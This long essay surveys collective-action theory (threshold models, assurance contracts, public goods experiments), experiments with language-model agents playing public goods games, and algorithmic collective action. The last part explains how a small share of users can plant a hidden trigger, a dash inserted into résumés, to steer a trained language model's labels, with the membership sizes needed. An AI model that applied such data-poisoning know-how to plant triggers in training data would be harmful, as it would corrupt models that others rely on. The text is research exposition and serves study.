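Schelling's title refers to ice hockey players who went without helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but he went without because the others did, and nobody would mind a rule requiring helmets. If the players feared ridicule, helmets would spread once enough of them wore one. If a helmet put its wearer at a disadvantage on the ice, each player would gain by taking his off however many others wore one, and only a rule would help.

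### Personal thresholds

People differ in how many others must act before they will join in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she gains more than she loses by acting. Suppose a worker would get $50 worth of satisfaction from joining a walkout, and the employer will divide $1,000 in penalties evenly among everyone who takes part. Her threshold is 20, because her share of the penalties falls below $50 only if at least 20 others take part.

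The $50 has to be something she gets only by taking part. A pay rise for all the staff does not count, because she would receive it even if she stayed at her desk. Only people who already have some private reason to join therefore have thresholds like hers.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold for rioting, from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window but nobody would follow, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters.

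The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, so Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what a crowd does. The second crowd stops partly because its members consider only how many people have already acted. If either person with threshold 2 joined anyway, the other would follow, and then everyone else.

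Other crowds can be just as sensitive. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes 12.2. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 that form at random in a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%. About half of these crowds would produce at most one rioter because, by chance, they lack people with the lowest thresholds.

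People may also pay more attention to friends than to strangers, which can let a small cluster keep up a behaviour that the wider population rejects. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, give the condition for this when people want to match their contacts. If matching on the new behaviour is worth twice as much as matching on the old one, at least a third of each member's contacts must belong to the cluster.

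### The participation curve

Schelling developed a general model of this kind in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he applied it to seminars, volleyball games, bank runs and revolutions. His diagram plots the number of people expected to take part on the horizontal axis and the number who would then take part on the vertical axis. The curve rises because a higher expected turnout satisfies more people's thresholds. A diagonal line marks the points where the two numbers are equal.

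*Threshold Models* (2009), a teaching text, has an example with ten people deciding whether to attend a rally:

| Expected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually attend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If people expect the turnout they saw last time, a rally of five grows to seven, then eight, then nine, but the tenth person never comes. A rally of three shrinks to two, then one, then nobody.

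The curve meets the diagonal at zero, four and nine. Zero and nine are stable, since turnout returns to them after a small change. Four is unstable. If exactly four people came last time, four will come again, but one more sends turnout towards nine and one fewer sends it towards zero. The critical mass for a rally of nine is therefore five. In general, a crossing is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, and unstable if it passes from below to above.

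In a larger population whose thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60%, the unstable point is 20%. A turnout of 25% grows to 30%, 40%, 60% and then 100%. At 25%, joining isn't yet worthwhile for people with a threshold of 50%, who join only after others have. The self-sustaining size is the share of participants above which joining is worthwhile for anyone still outside, which here is 60%. It equals the unstable point if everyone has the same threshold, a useful simplification for a large collective of platform users.

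When people's thresholds are shares of the group, an organiser can also raise participation by expelling those who would never join. In another example from *Threshold Models*, two thirds of a group take part and one eighth never would. Expelling that eighth raises the participants' share to 76%, which draws in more people until all the remaining members take part.

### Early and late contributions

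Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, studied how *e* changes as contributions add up. This depends on the production function, the relation between the total contributed and the amount of the good or the chance of getting it. In their example, residents telephone city hall about a pothole. In a prosperous area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, and further calls raise it to 70%, 80%, 85%, 88% and 90%. In a poor area with little influence, 20 calls give a 1% chance, 40 calls 10%, and 60 calls 90%.

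If the repair is worth $50 to each resident and a call takes $1 worth of trouble, the first call in the prosperous area brings the caller an expected $20, the second $15 and the fifth $1.50. The sixth brings only $1, so nobody gains by making it. These decelerating returns encourage free riding, because a resident who expects five others to call has no reason to call herself.

In the poor area, returns accelerate. The first 20 calls bring each caller an average of 2.5 cents, the next 20 an average of 22.5 cents, and the 20 after that an average of $2. If 40 people had already called, others would gain by following them. But nobody gains by going first, so nobody calls, and there is no repair to free ride on.

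Decelerating returns make a campaign easy to start but hard to finish. Oliver and her colleagues imagined a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose owners would lose an average of $20,000 each if the local school closed. If the first $10,000 for a lawyer gives a 90% chance of saving the school, 630 owners would gain by contributing. The next $10,000 raises the chance only to 92%, and no owner has enough at stake to pay for that. With so many owners willing to pay the first sum, each might wait for another to do it. Oliver and her colleagues thought that someone would usually pay, most likely an owner with a lot to lose.

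If the lawyer instead achieves little until the case reaches court, the first contributions are nearly worthless. In one version, an owner named Jones who pays the first $10,000 raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, so he would need $641,026 at stake to break even. With $30,000 at stake, he would still gain if he were sure his example would bring in the other $90,000 needed to win. Oliver and her co-authors called the few people who make such early contributions the "critical mass" and believed that mass movements depend on them. They supported this with examples and simulations rather than a study of actual movements.

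A campaign that gets started may also stall. In Jones's case, $80,000 gives a 56% chance of success, and the last $20,000 adds the other 44 percentage points. An owner with $20,000 at stake gets back an average of only 44 cents for each of those last dollars. Accelerating returns produce a bandwagon only if contributors eventually get back more than they put in.

A contract among the owners can solve this. Suppose they agree that each will pay a set amount, $100,000 in all, and that everyone gets their money back if anyone fails to pay. Jones can then compare his $10,000 with the result of the whole campaign, and he gains if he has more than $10,000 at stake.

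### Pledges that depend on other people's

An agreement like Jones's is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) explained what such a pledge can and cannot do, using the example of a town that needs a dike against a flood. A resident may stay at home because she fears that too few others will help and her work will be wasted, or because she expects enough others to help without her.

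The table gives Tabarrok's payoffs for one resident, with an assumed payment of 10 to anyone who signs a dominant assurance contract that fails.

| Her choice | Too few help, even with her | Her help makes up the number | Enough help without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without a pledge | –100 | 900 | 900 |
| Sign an assurance contract | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Sign a dominant assurance contract | 10 | 900 | 900 |
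| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 950 |

If the mayor starts work only when enough people have signed, nobody can lose 100 on a dike that fails. But a resident who expects enough signatures without hers is still better off not signing, since she ends up with 950 instead of 900. The mayor can rule out that case by starting work only if everyone signs. Everyone signing is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing, because one signature achieves nothing without the rest. If signing takes even a short walk to the town hall, a resident who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too.

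Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract removes the second equilibrium. Under the contract, an entrepreneur builds the dike and charges each signer a fee if enough people sign, and pays the signers if too few do. If the contract requires every resident to sign, signing is each resident's best choice whatever she expects the others to do. In theory the entrepreneur never has to pay, because the promise of payment makes everyone sign. He can charge each resident almost as much as the dike is worth to her, unless rivals offer cheaper contracts.

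However, if everyone must sign, a single resident who doesn't want the dike can block the contract. If the contract needs fewer signatures, free riding returns, because residents again have to work out who will sign.

The entrepreneur also may not know how much each person values the good. Tabarrok found that if these values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the entrepreneur does best by requiring about half the group to sign. The contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

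*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes the related objection that these contracts cannot raise much when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. Tabarrok's formula supports this. With 100 people, the good is worth about $5,000 in total, and the entrepreneur can expect to earn at most about $200. With 10,000 people, it is worth about $500,000, and he can expect about $2,000. Tabarrok wrote that profit would grow in proportion to the size of the group, but profit also depends on the chance that exactly the required number of people sign, which shrinks as the group grows. This contract is therefore also limited by how hard it is to make a contribution pivotal in a large group.

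The dominant assurance contract works better when people value the good about equally. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that it has worked in laboratory experiments he ran with two colleagues, although this is the inventor's own account.

### Pledges to speak in public

A refund cannot protect someone who signs a complaint about her employer, because the employer will still know who she is. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) adapts the conditional pledge to this problem. Employees sign a letter in private. If enough sign, for example at least 200, an administrator publishes the letter and all the names at once. Otherwise he destroys it without revealing who signed.

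In Cashman's smaller example, one person has already spoken publicly and four colleagues agree with her. One of the four needs two names on the letter, including her own, before she feels safe. Another needs three, and the last two need five. If they sign publicly one at a time, the letter stops at three names because the next signer would be only the fourth, even though all five would be safe together. Asking the last two to sign at noon does not solve the problem, since one might sign and the other might not. A private contract can hold both signatures and publish them simultaneously. A further colleague who needs six names can then add hers openly.

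To decide whose names to release, the administrator counts the private signatures together with the names already public and removes anyone whose pledge requires a larger group. Removing people shrinks the group, so he repeats the check until no one else is removed. He then publishes the remaining names together and keeps the others secret.

For instance, suppose three names are public and two colleagues have signed privately, one who needs five names and one who needs seven. They would bring the total to five, so the administrator strikes out the one who needs seven. That leaves four names, so he also strikes out the one who needs five and publishes nothing. If another colleague who needs five had also signed, the administrator would have published the names of both colleagues who need five.

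Cashman proves that this rule publishes the largest group of signers in which everyone is protected, as long as an extra name never makes anyone less safe. That assumption fails if one signer's bad reputation harms the rest. The administrator rarely knows what co-signers each person needs to be protected, so Cashman suggests either using a simpler test, such as 500 signatures including 100 from tenured staff, or asking signers to state their own requirements.

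People may not sign even when publication is safe. If signing takes no effort and stays secret, nobody can lose by it, and everyone signing is an equilibrium. When no one could safely speak alone, everyone abstaining is also an equilibrium, because a single signature would never be published. Cashman argues that we should expect everyone to sign, because signing is never worse than abstaining and is sometimes better.

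That argument fails if signing is even slightly troublesome. Suppose two employees would be safe only if they published together, and each values joint publication at $100 and would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of signing. Each should sign only if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the other will.

The private list could also leak. A public call for everyone to speak on the same day avoids this because nobody holds a list, but too few people may answer for them to be safe. Cashman shows that no public call can guarantee safety beyond the point where one-by-one signing stops, if organisers name people only with their consent and any one person might act while the others fail to. A call can still make the risk small if many people answer independently and expected turnout is comfortably above the number needed.

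Cashman's model gives no benefit to someone whose name is never published, which leaves out the usual reason for free riding. An employee who wants the policy changed but does not care about speaking out would benefit from a successful letter without signing it. The contract protects her from being exposed as one of a few signers, but she has a reason to sign only if she wants to be on the letter or thinks it might fail without her.

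## What people and AI agents do in experiments

Union members keep paying dues partly because of services and social pressure, so membership records can't show how much a sense of duty matters. Experimenters can remove the services and the social pressure by asking anonymous strangers to divide real money between themselves and a group.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the linear public goods game. Each of *n* players receives *y* tokens, puts some of them into a common pool and keeps the rest. If player *i* contributes g_i tokens, she earns

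π_i = y – g_i + a × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n).

Here *a* is the individual return, the amount that every player gets for each token in the pool. Experimenters set *a* < 1 < *na*, so a contributed token is worth less to the contributor than one she keeps, but more to the group.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put players in groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens and set the individual return at 0.4, meaning that each token contributed earns every member 0.4 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while the others earn 24 each. A player loses 0.6 tokens on each token she contributes, whatever the others do, so one who wants only money should contribute nothing. The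 thousand farmers play the same game with an individual return of 0.005.

Playing ten rounds does not change this prediction if all the players are selfish, know this about each other and know when the game will end. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so they contribute nothing. Their choices in the ninth round therefore cannot affect the tenth, so they contribute nothing in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

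### High at first, then falling

Marwell and Ames ran twelve experiments by telephone and post with players who did not know each other (*Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, 1981). In the basic version, they gave high-school students in Wisconsin 225 tokens each and told them that they belonged to a group of 80. A student earned one cent for each token she kept. For each token she contributed, the group earned an average of 2.2 cents, of which she got one eightieth. A student who contributed all 225 tokens gave up $2.25 and got back about six cents.

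The students contributed 42% of their tokens. Marwell and Ames had also asked seven experts, six of them economists, what theory predicted for a similar version. One economist declined to answer. Four of the six who answered said theory predicted no contributions, although the six experts' own predictions averaged about 20%.

Most changes to the game made little difference. Students contributed 51% when the pool paid almost nothing below a threshold, and 47% when they had played before. But raising the stakes fivefold brought contributions down to about 30%. In another version, the players were about to move into a university hall and had to spend the pool's earnings on something for their whole floor, such as a party. They contributed 84%, compared with 43% when they could take their shares in cash, which was the opposite of what Marwell and Ames had expected.

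Economics graduate students contributed only 20%. Marwell and Ames thought that economics might attract people who free ride or might teach people to do so. The first explanation seems likelier, since the students were in their first semester and only two of the 32 could name the theory behind the experiment.

More than three quarters of the other players thought a fair person would contribute about half or more. Players contributed most if they both set a high standard of fairness and said they had been concerned about fairness when deciding. This fits the idea that people want to do their part, although some may have called their choice fair only after making it.

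Most of these players made a single decision. When people play repeatedly, contributions fall sharply. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 repeated experiments in which contributions averaged 40–60% in the first rounds, but 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing in the last round.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, varied the number of rounds and found that contributions fell more slowly in longer games. In two games of 40 rounds, contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%, and in one of 60 rounds they fell from 51% to 19.2%. This is evidence against the explanation that people simply need several rounds to learn that contributing loses money. If players only needed practice, ten rounds should have had the same effect in every game. The players in the longest game had also played several times before. They may have contributed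 partly to encourage the others, which is worth less as the end approaches.

### Group size and the individual return

As a group grows, each member often gets back less from her own contribution. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of group size from the effect of this lower return by comparing groups of four and ten with individual returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Players contributed more when the return was higher. With the same return, groups of ten contributed no less than groups of four, so larger groups free rode more only when the return fell as well.

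Isaac and colleagues extended this to groups of 40 and 100. Most of their 1,908 participants were students who made one decision every few days and earned credit towards their course grade instead of cash. With a return of 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the smaller ones. With a return of 0.75, group size made no difference. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. In the groups of 100, over a third of members were absent in each of the later rounds, and 37–39% were recorded as contributing nothing in the last one. Most of these apparent free riders had probably not logged on.

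An individual return of 0.3 in a group of 100 means that each token contributed earns the group 30 tokens in total, and few real causes return that much. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, came closer to Olson's latent group. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash, with individual returns as low as 0.02.

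| Group size | Individual return | Group's return per token | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

When each contributed token returned 0.04 tokens to every player, groups of 100 contributed nearly as much as groups of eight. When it returned 0.02, groups of 100 contributed only half as much as the groups of eight, even though a contributed token earned the whole group two tokens at either size. Players therefore cared about their own return. They also seem to have cared about the benefit to others, since groups of 100 contributed more than groups of 60 with the same individual return.

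Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when the gain from everyone contributing is more obvious. They measure this by subtracting 1/*n*, the return at which the group breaks even, from the individual return. For the thousand farmers the difference is 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004, close to the 0.003 of the groups that averaged 11%. Olson predicted that such groups would provide nothing, which was clearly wrong for the first round but much less so for the last.

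### Contributing if others do

Contributions may fall because many people contribute only if others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had each player fill in a table showing how much she would contribute for every average contribution the others might make. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen group member, so everyone had a reason to take it seriously. About a third of the players were free riders, who entered zero in every row, as a selfish player should. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Altruism or the pleasure of giving does not easily explain this pattern because, as *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes, theories based on either motive predict that a person will contribute the same amount in this game whatever the others do.

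A single free rider can bring contributions close to zero in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose three players in a group of four each contribute the average of what the other three members contributed in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start with 10 tokens each, they contribute 6.7 each in the second round, and their contributions fall by a third in every round after that. By the tenth round they contribute about 0.3 tokens each, so their behavior looks much like the free rider's. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that contributions in a simulation of conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7% of the tokens, closely matching the decline among people.

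Some players may have misunderstood the game. A player who wrongly thinks that she earns more by following the average fills in the same table as a conditional cooperator who wants to match the others, an ambiguity that *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes. The table therefore cannot show how many people want to return a favour.

The pattern is robust, whatever its cause. Thöni and Volk (2018) found a similar share of conditional cooperators across 17 experiments, and *Conditional cooperation and group size* (2023) found that the share stays the same when people fill in the table for groups of different sizes. In an early experiment that points the other way, Marwell and Ames told 16 players that their group had contributed 7% so far and another 16 that it had contributed 88%. The two sets of players ended up contributing 43% and 44%,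 but they could have committed many of their tokens before they heard the figure.

### Does a large turnout attract people?

If people match what others do, news of a large turnout should help a protest grow, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (2019) tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games*, during Hong Kong's anti-authoritarian movement. They asked university students whether they planned to join an upcoming march and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told some of the students, chosen at random, how many others were planning to attend. Afterwards they asked the students whether they had gone.

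Students became less likely to join the march when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that it would be lower. They may have wanted the march to succeed but felt less needed in a large crowd. If so, their choice resembles that of the residents in the prosperous area with the pothole, where each telephone call adds less than the one before. Students may also have thought that joining a small march showed more commitment.

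Hager, Hensel, Hermle and Roth (2022) found the opposite among supporters of a left-leaning movement in Germany. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, they gave supporters of left-leaning and right-leaning movements either a high or a low official estimate of the turnout on their own side. The high estimate made left-leaning supporters more willing to protest and right-leaning supporters less willing. Hager and his co-authors attribute the difference to stronger social motives on the left. They measured whether people intended to protest, whereas the Hong Kong experiment asked whether they had done so. An organiser who advertises a large expected turnout may therefore attract people who want company but discourage those who want to feel needed.

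### Paying to punish free riders

In the basic game, the only way to respond to a free rider is to contribute less, which also hurts everyone else. Fehr and Gächter let players punish individuals. In their experiment, 112 students in Zurich played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each other player had contributed and could then buy punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

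| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group every round | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New random group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round when they could punish each other, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round when they could not. Players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others in their group received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

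Punishing costs tokens, so selfish players should leave it to others, which is called second-order free riding. But in a group that stays together, the punisher can gain from it. Most punished players in these groups contributed more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. That increase earns every member, including the punisher, 1.8 tokens, which is more than the first punishment point costs.

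The new random groups offer a cleaner test because a player has only a 3 in 23 chance of meeting any particular person again in the next round, so punishing that person will almost always cost her more than she gains. Players still punished free riders, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to a strong dislike of being the "sucker". This dislike helps explain why people confront a colleague who doesn't pay union dues even when they could leave it to someone else.

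Punishment also destroys money, so total earnings were at first lower with it than without it. The groups that stayed together earned more with punishment from the fourth round on and ended about 20% ahead, but the new random groups gained only in the last two rounds. Players occasionally punished high contributors too, perhaps in revenge.

Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) compared groups of four and 40 and found that punishment was still effective in the larger groups if the individual return stayed the same. The means of punishing already existed in their experiment, and creating it is harder. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let players set up an institution that would change the rules of the game. Such institutions almost never formed successfully when the group grew from four people to eight or twelve. This fits Olson's view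 that large organisations often begin as small ones.

People contribute more when they talk to one another, even if nobody can enforce a promise. Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), found a large average effect. The effect was stronger for conversations in person than for written messages, and stronger in larger groups.

### Language models as players

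Researchers have begun to run the same game with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006.

Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token either to give another agent one token or to take three away. The prompts explained the rules but did not suggest a goal.

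The table shows the results. An agent counts as a free rider in any round in which it contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
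| o3-mini, high reasoning | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. The o1-mini agents gradually left the group with sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One agent explained that it could earn the most by contributing nothing, because a group without sanctions could not make anyone cooperate.

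The paper's title fits the two o1 models better than o3-mini, whose average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting each come from a single run, while the other figures each come from five. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI. They contributed less than OpenAI's conventional models, but the experiment cannot show whether other developers' reasoning models also contribute less than their conventional ones.

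Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment takes a total of four tokens from the two of them. This explains how GPT-4o's agents, which almost never punished, could earn more than Llama's (48.1 tokens a round against 46.8) while contributing less.

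Later work suggests that AI agents do not usually free ride. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies* compared twelve models with data on people, and eleven of them had complete results for the public goods game. Eight of the eleven started with contributions close to those of people, but by the final round none was close. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed exactly the same and one contributed less. Predictions of human behavior based on these models would therefore usually miss the decline in contributions, which is among the most reliable findings about people.

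Differences between the games make such results hard to compare. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) told its agents in the prompt that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided such hints. When Isaac and colleagues gave some human players a similar explanation of how the group could earn the most, it made no significant difference, but models may be more sensitive to wording.

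The stakes vary as well. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an agent loses between 3% and 63% of what it contributes, depending on the version. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents keep their earnings from one round to the next, and the experimenters triple the pool. Ten agents that contributed everything for ten rounds would each turn 10 tokens into 590,490. People in the standard game start every round with the same number of tokens, so they never have this much to gain from early cooperation.

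### When the agent acts for someone

The agents in these games have no user. Their tokens buy nothing, and nobody has told them whose interests to serve. Suppose a farmer lets an agent manage her accounts, and the lobby asks it for $100. An agent that contributed as readily as the Llama agents would leave her about $99.50 worse off, while one that behaved like the o1-mini agents would probably keep the money. Keeping it is what she wanted if she asked the agent to maximise her income, but not if she thinks she should pay her part. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues regard free riding as a failure to cooperate, but an agent that contributes can also be failing to do what its user asked.

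The games are more informative about what a model does when its instructions leave the choice open. Even then, a user's agent would often interact with agents running on other models, whereas each group in *Corrupted by Reasoning* used only one model. The results therefore do not show whether Llama's agents would keep contributing alongside free riders, or how much their users would lose if they did.

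A model's default behaviour could matter a great deal if many people use the same model. If all thousand farmers left the decision to one model with the same instructions, their agents would probably make the same choice, and the lobby would receive either about $100,000 or almost nothing. A farmer who changed her agent's instructions would affect only her own payment, so a selfish farmer would still gain by telling her agent not to pay. But the developer that sets the default would in effect be choosing for every farmer who left it unchanged.

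## When it pays to join a collective that steers a learning algorithm

Online platforms train algorithms on data from their users, so users who coordinate can change what an algorithm learns. Algorithmic collective action is coordinated behaviour by a platform's users or workers that is meant to change what its algorithm does. One user among 100,000 has hardly any effect, just as one farmer's $100 hardly changes the tariff. But a few hundred users acting together can sometimes get almost everything they want, and much of the benefit may go only to those who take part. Joining can then be rational even for someone who cares only about her own gain.

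### How a small group can steer a classifier

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the basic model. Each user of a platform supplies one data point, which consists of features and a label. On a site for freelancers, the features might be the text of a résumé and the label a skill such as "web developer". A fraction α of the users, the collective size, alter their data according to an agreed rule. The firm then trains a classifier, a program that predicts labels from features, on the mixture

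P = αP* + (1 – α)P₀,

where P₀ is the distribution of the unaltered data and P* is that of the collective's altered data. The collective's success, S(α), runs from 0 to 1.

Hardt and colleagues consider two goals for such a collective. To plant a signal, members add something, such as an unusual character, to their features and give their data the label they want. Success is the probability that the classifier would give this label to a randomly chosen user if that user inserted the same character. To erase a signal, members try to make the classifier ignore some information, such as the length of a video. They leave their features alone but change their labels to whatever would be most likely if nobody knew the length. Success is the probability that removing the information leaves the prediction for a randomly chosen user unchanged.

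Planting works because the classifier predicts whichever label is most common among similar data. If almost nobody outside the collective uses the character, even a small collective can supply most of the examples that contain it. Hardt and colleagues derive this lower bound on success:

S(α) ≥ 1 – ((1 – α)/α) × [((1 – ε)Δ + ε)/(1 – 2ε)] × ξ.

Here ξ is the share of the unaltered data that already contains the signal. Δ is the largest amount by which any other label's probability exceeds the desired label's in such data, so it lies between 0 and 1. ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, for which ε = 0.

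The version published in 2023 had a simpler form, 1 – ((1 – α)/α)Δξ – ε/(1 – ε). Hardt and colleagues corrected it in 2024 after Etienne Gauthier pointed out a mistake in how they had treated imperfect classifiers. For an optimal classifier, both versions reduce to

S(α) ≥ 1 – ((1 – α)/α) × Δξ.

If Δξ is 0.001, a collective with α = 0.25% has a success of at least 0.601, and one with α = 1% at least 0.901. Actual success may be higher. For example, if the character occurs in the same mix of résumés inside and outside the collective, and competing labels are equally strong in all of them, success jumps from 0 to 1 once α passes about 0.1%.

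Erasing a signal usually takes many more people. For an optimal classifier, the bound is

S(α) ≥ 1 – 2τ(1 – α)/α,

where τ measures how much the information affects the labels. More precisely, it is the largest change in any label's probability when the information becomes known, averaged over users. If τ is 0.05, guaranteeing a success of 0.6 takes 20% of users, compared with 0.25% for the planted signal. The more the information affects the labels, the more users may want to erase it, and the larger the collective has to be. Members also need to know which label would be most likely without the information. A single user can seldom work this out, but a collective can estimate it by pooling its members' data.

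### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They used 25,000 of them to train a small language model to predict which of ten computing skills each freelancer had. Before training, they inserted a small dash every 20 words in a random fraction of these résumés and changed the label to a target skill. They then inserted the dash into the other 4,783 résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target skill.

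The model did so consistently when the collective made up less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. The spacing of the dashes made little difference, and longer training made small collectives more effective. The labels came from the opening words of each résumé, so a real freelancer could probably have changed her label by describing herself differently, which might mean claiming a skill she did not have.

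The collective needed more members when it could change only the text. It added the dash only to résumés that already had the target skill, and the strategy worked when about 10% of those résumés carried it. That was 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the target skill first. The strategy worked much better after the researchers randomised some of the other labels, which weakened the competing signals.

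Hardt and colleagues' theory also implies that a collective needs more people if its members can plant a signal in their text but cannot change their labels. If every résumé has at least a 10% chance of the target label and ξ is 0.001, guaranteeing a success of 0.6 against an optimal classifier this way takes 2.25% of users.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that a small collective can succeed with a rare signal, but not its exact numbers. The dash was unique to the altered résumés, so ξ was practically zero, and the bound implies complete success for a collective of any size. But in the experiment, success rose along an S-shaped curve as the collective grew. A real model needs enough examples to learn the association, and the bound does not account for this.

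### When joining pays

At the end of their paper, Hardt and colleagues ask whether users would join such a collective. Joining costs a user *c*, which might be a fee or the trouble of coordinating. A member's benefit is S(α), and a non-member receives a fraction γ of it anyway. This fraction is the free-riding share. Joining pays if

S(α) – c > γS(α), or S(α) > c/(1 – γ).

Suppose a platform has 100,000 freelancers, complete success would be worth $100 to each member, and joining costs $30. In the model's units, *c* is 0.3. If outsiders get half of what members get, joining pays when success exceeds 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With an optimal classifier and Δξ = 0.001, a collective reaches that level at about 250 members. The table treats the lower bound as the actual success.

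| Members | Success | Member's gain after costs | Outsider's gain if γ = 0.5 | Outsider's gain if γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | –$29.90 | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| 200 | 0.501 | $20.10 | $25.05 | $40.08 |
| 250 | 0.601 | $30.10 | $30.05 | $48.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.901 | $60.10 | $45.05 | $72.08 |
| Nearly everyone | 1.000 | $70.00 | $50.00 | $80.00 |

The self-sustaining size is therefore about 0.25% when γ is 0.5, and members of a smaller collective do better by leaving. When γ is 0.8, success would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible, so outsiders do better than members at every size. With this cost, no collective can sustain itself if γ is 0.7 or more. The self-sustaining size rises steeply as γ approaches that limit, from 0.4% at γ = 0.6 to 3% at γ = 0.69.

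The part of the benefit that only members receive, (1 – γ)S(α), has the same effect as a selective incentive. Unlike the farm lobby's crop insurance, it comes from the collective's own success and grows with its membership. If γ is 1, members receive nothing extra. A member then gives up *c* for something she would have had anyway, and Olson's conclusion applies again.

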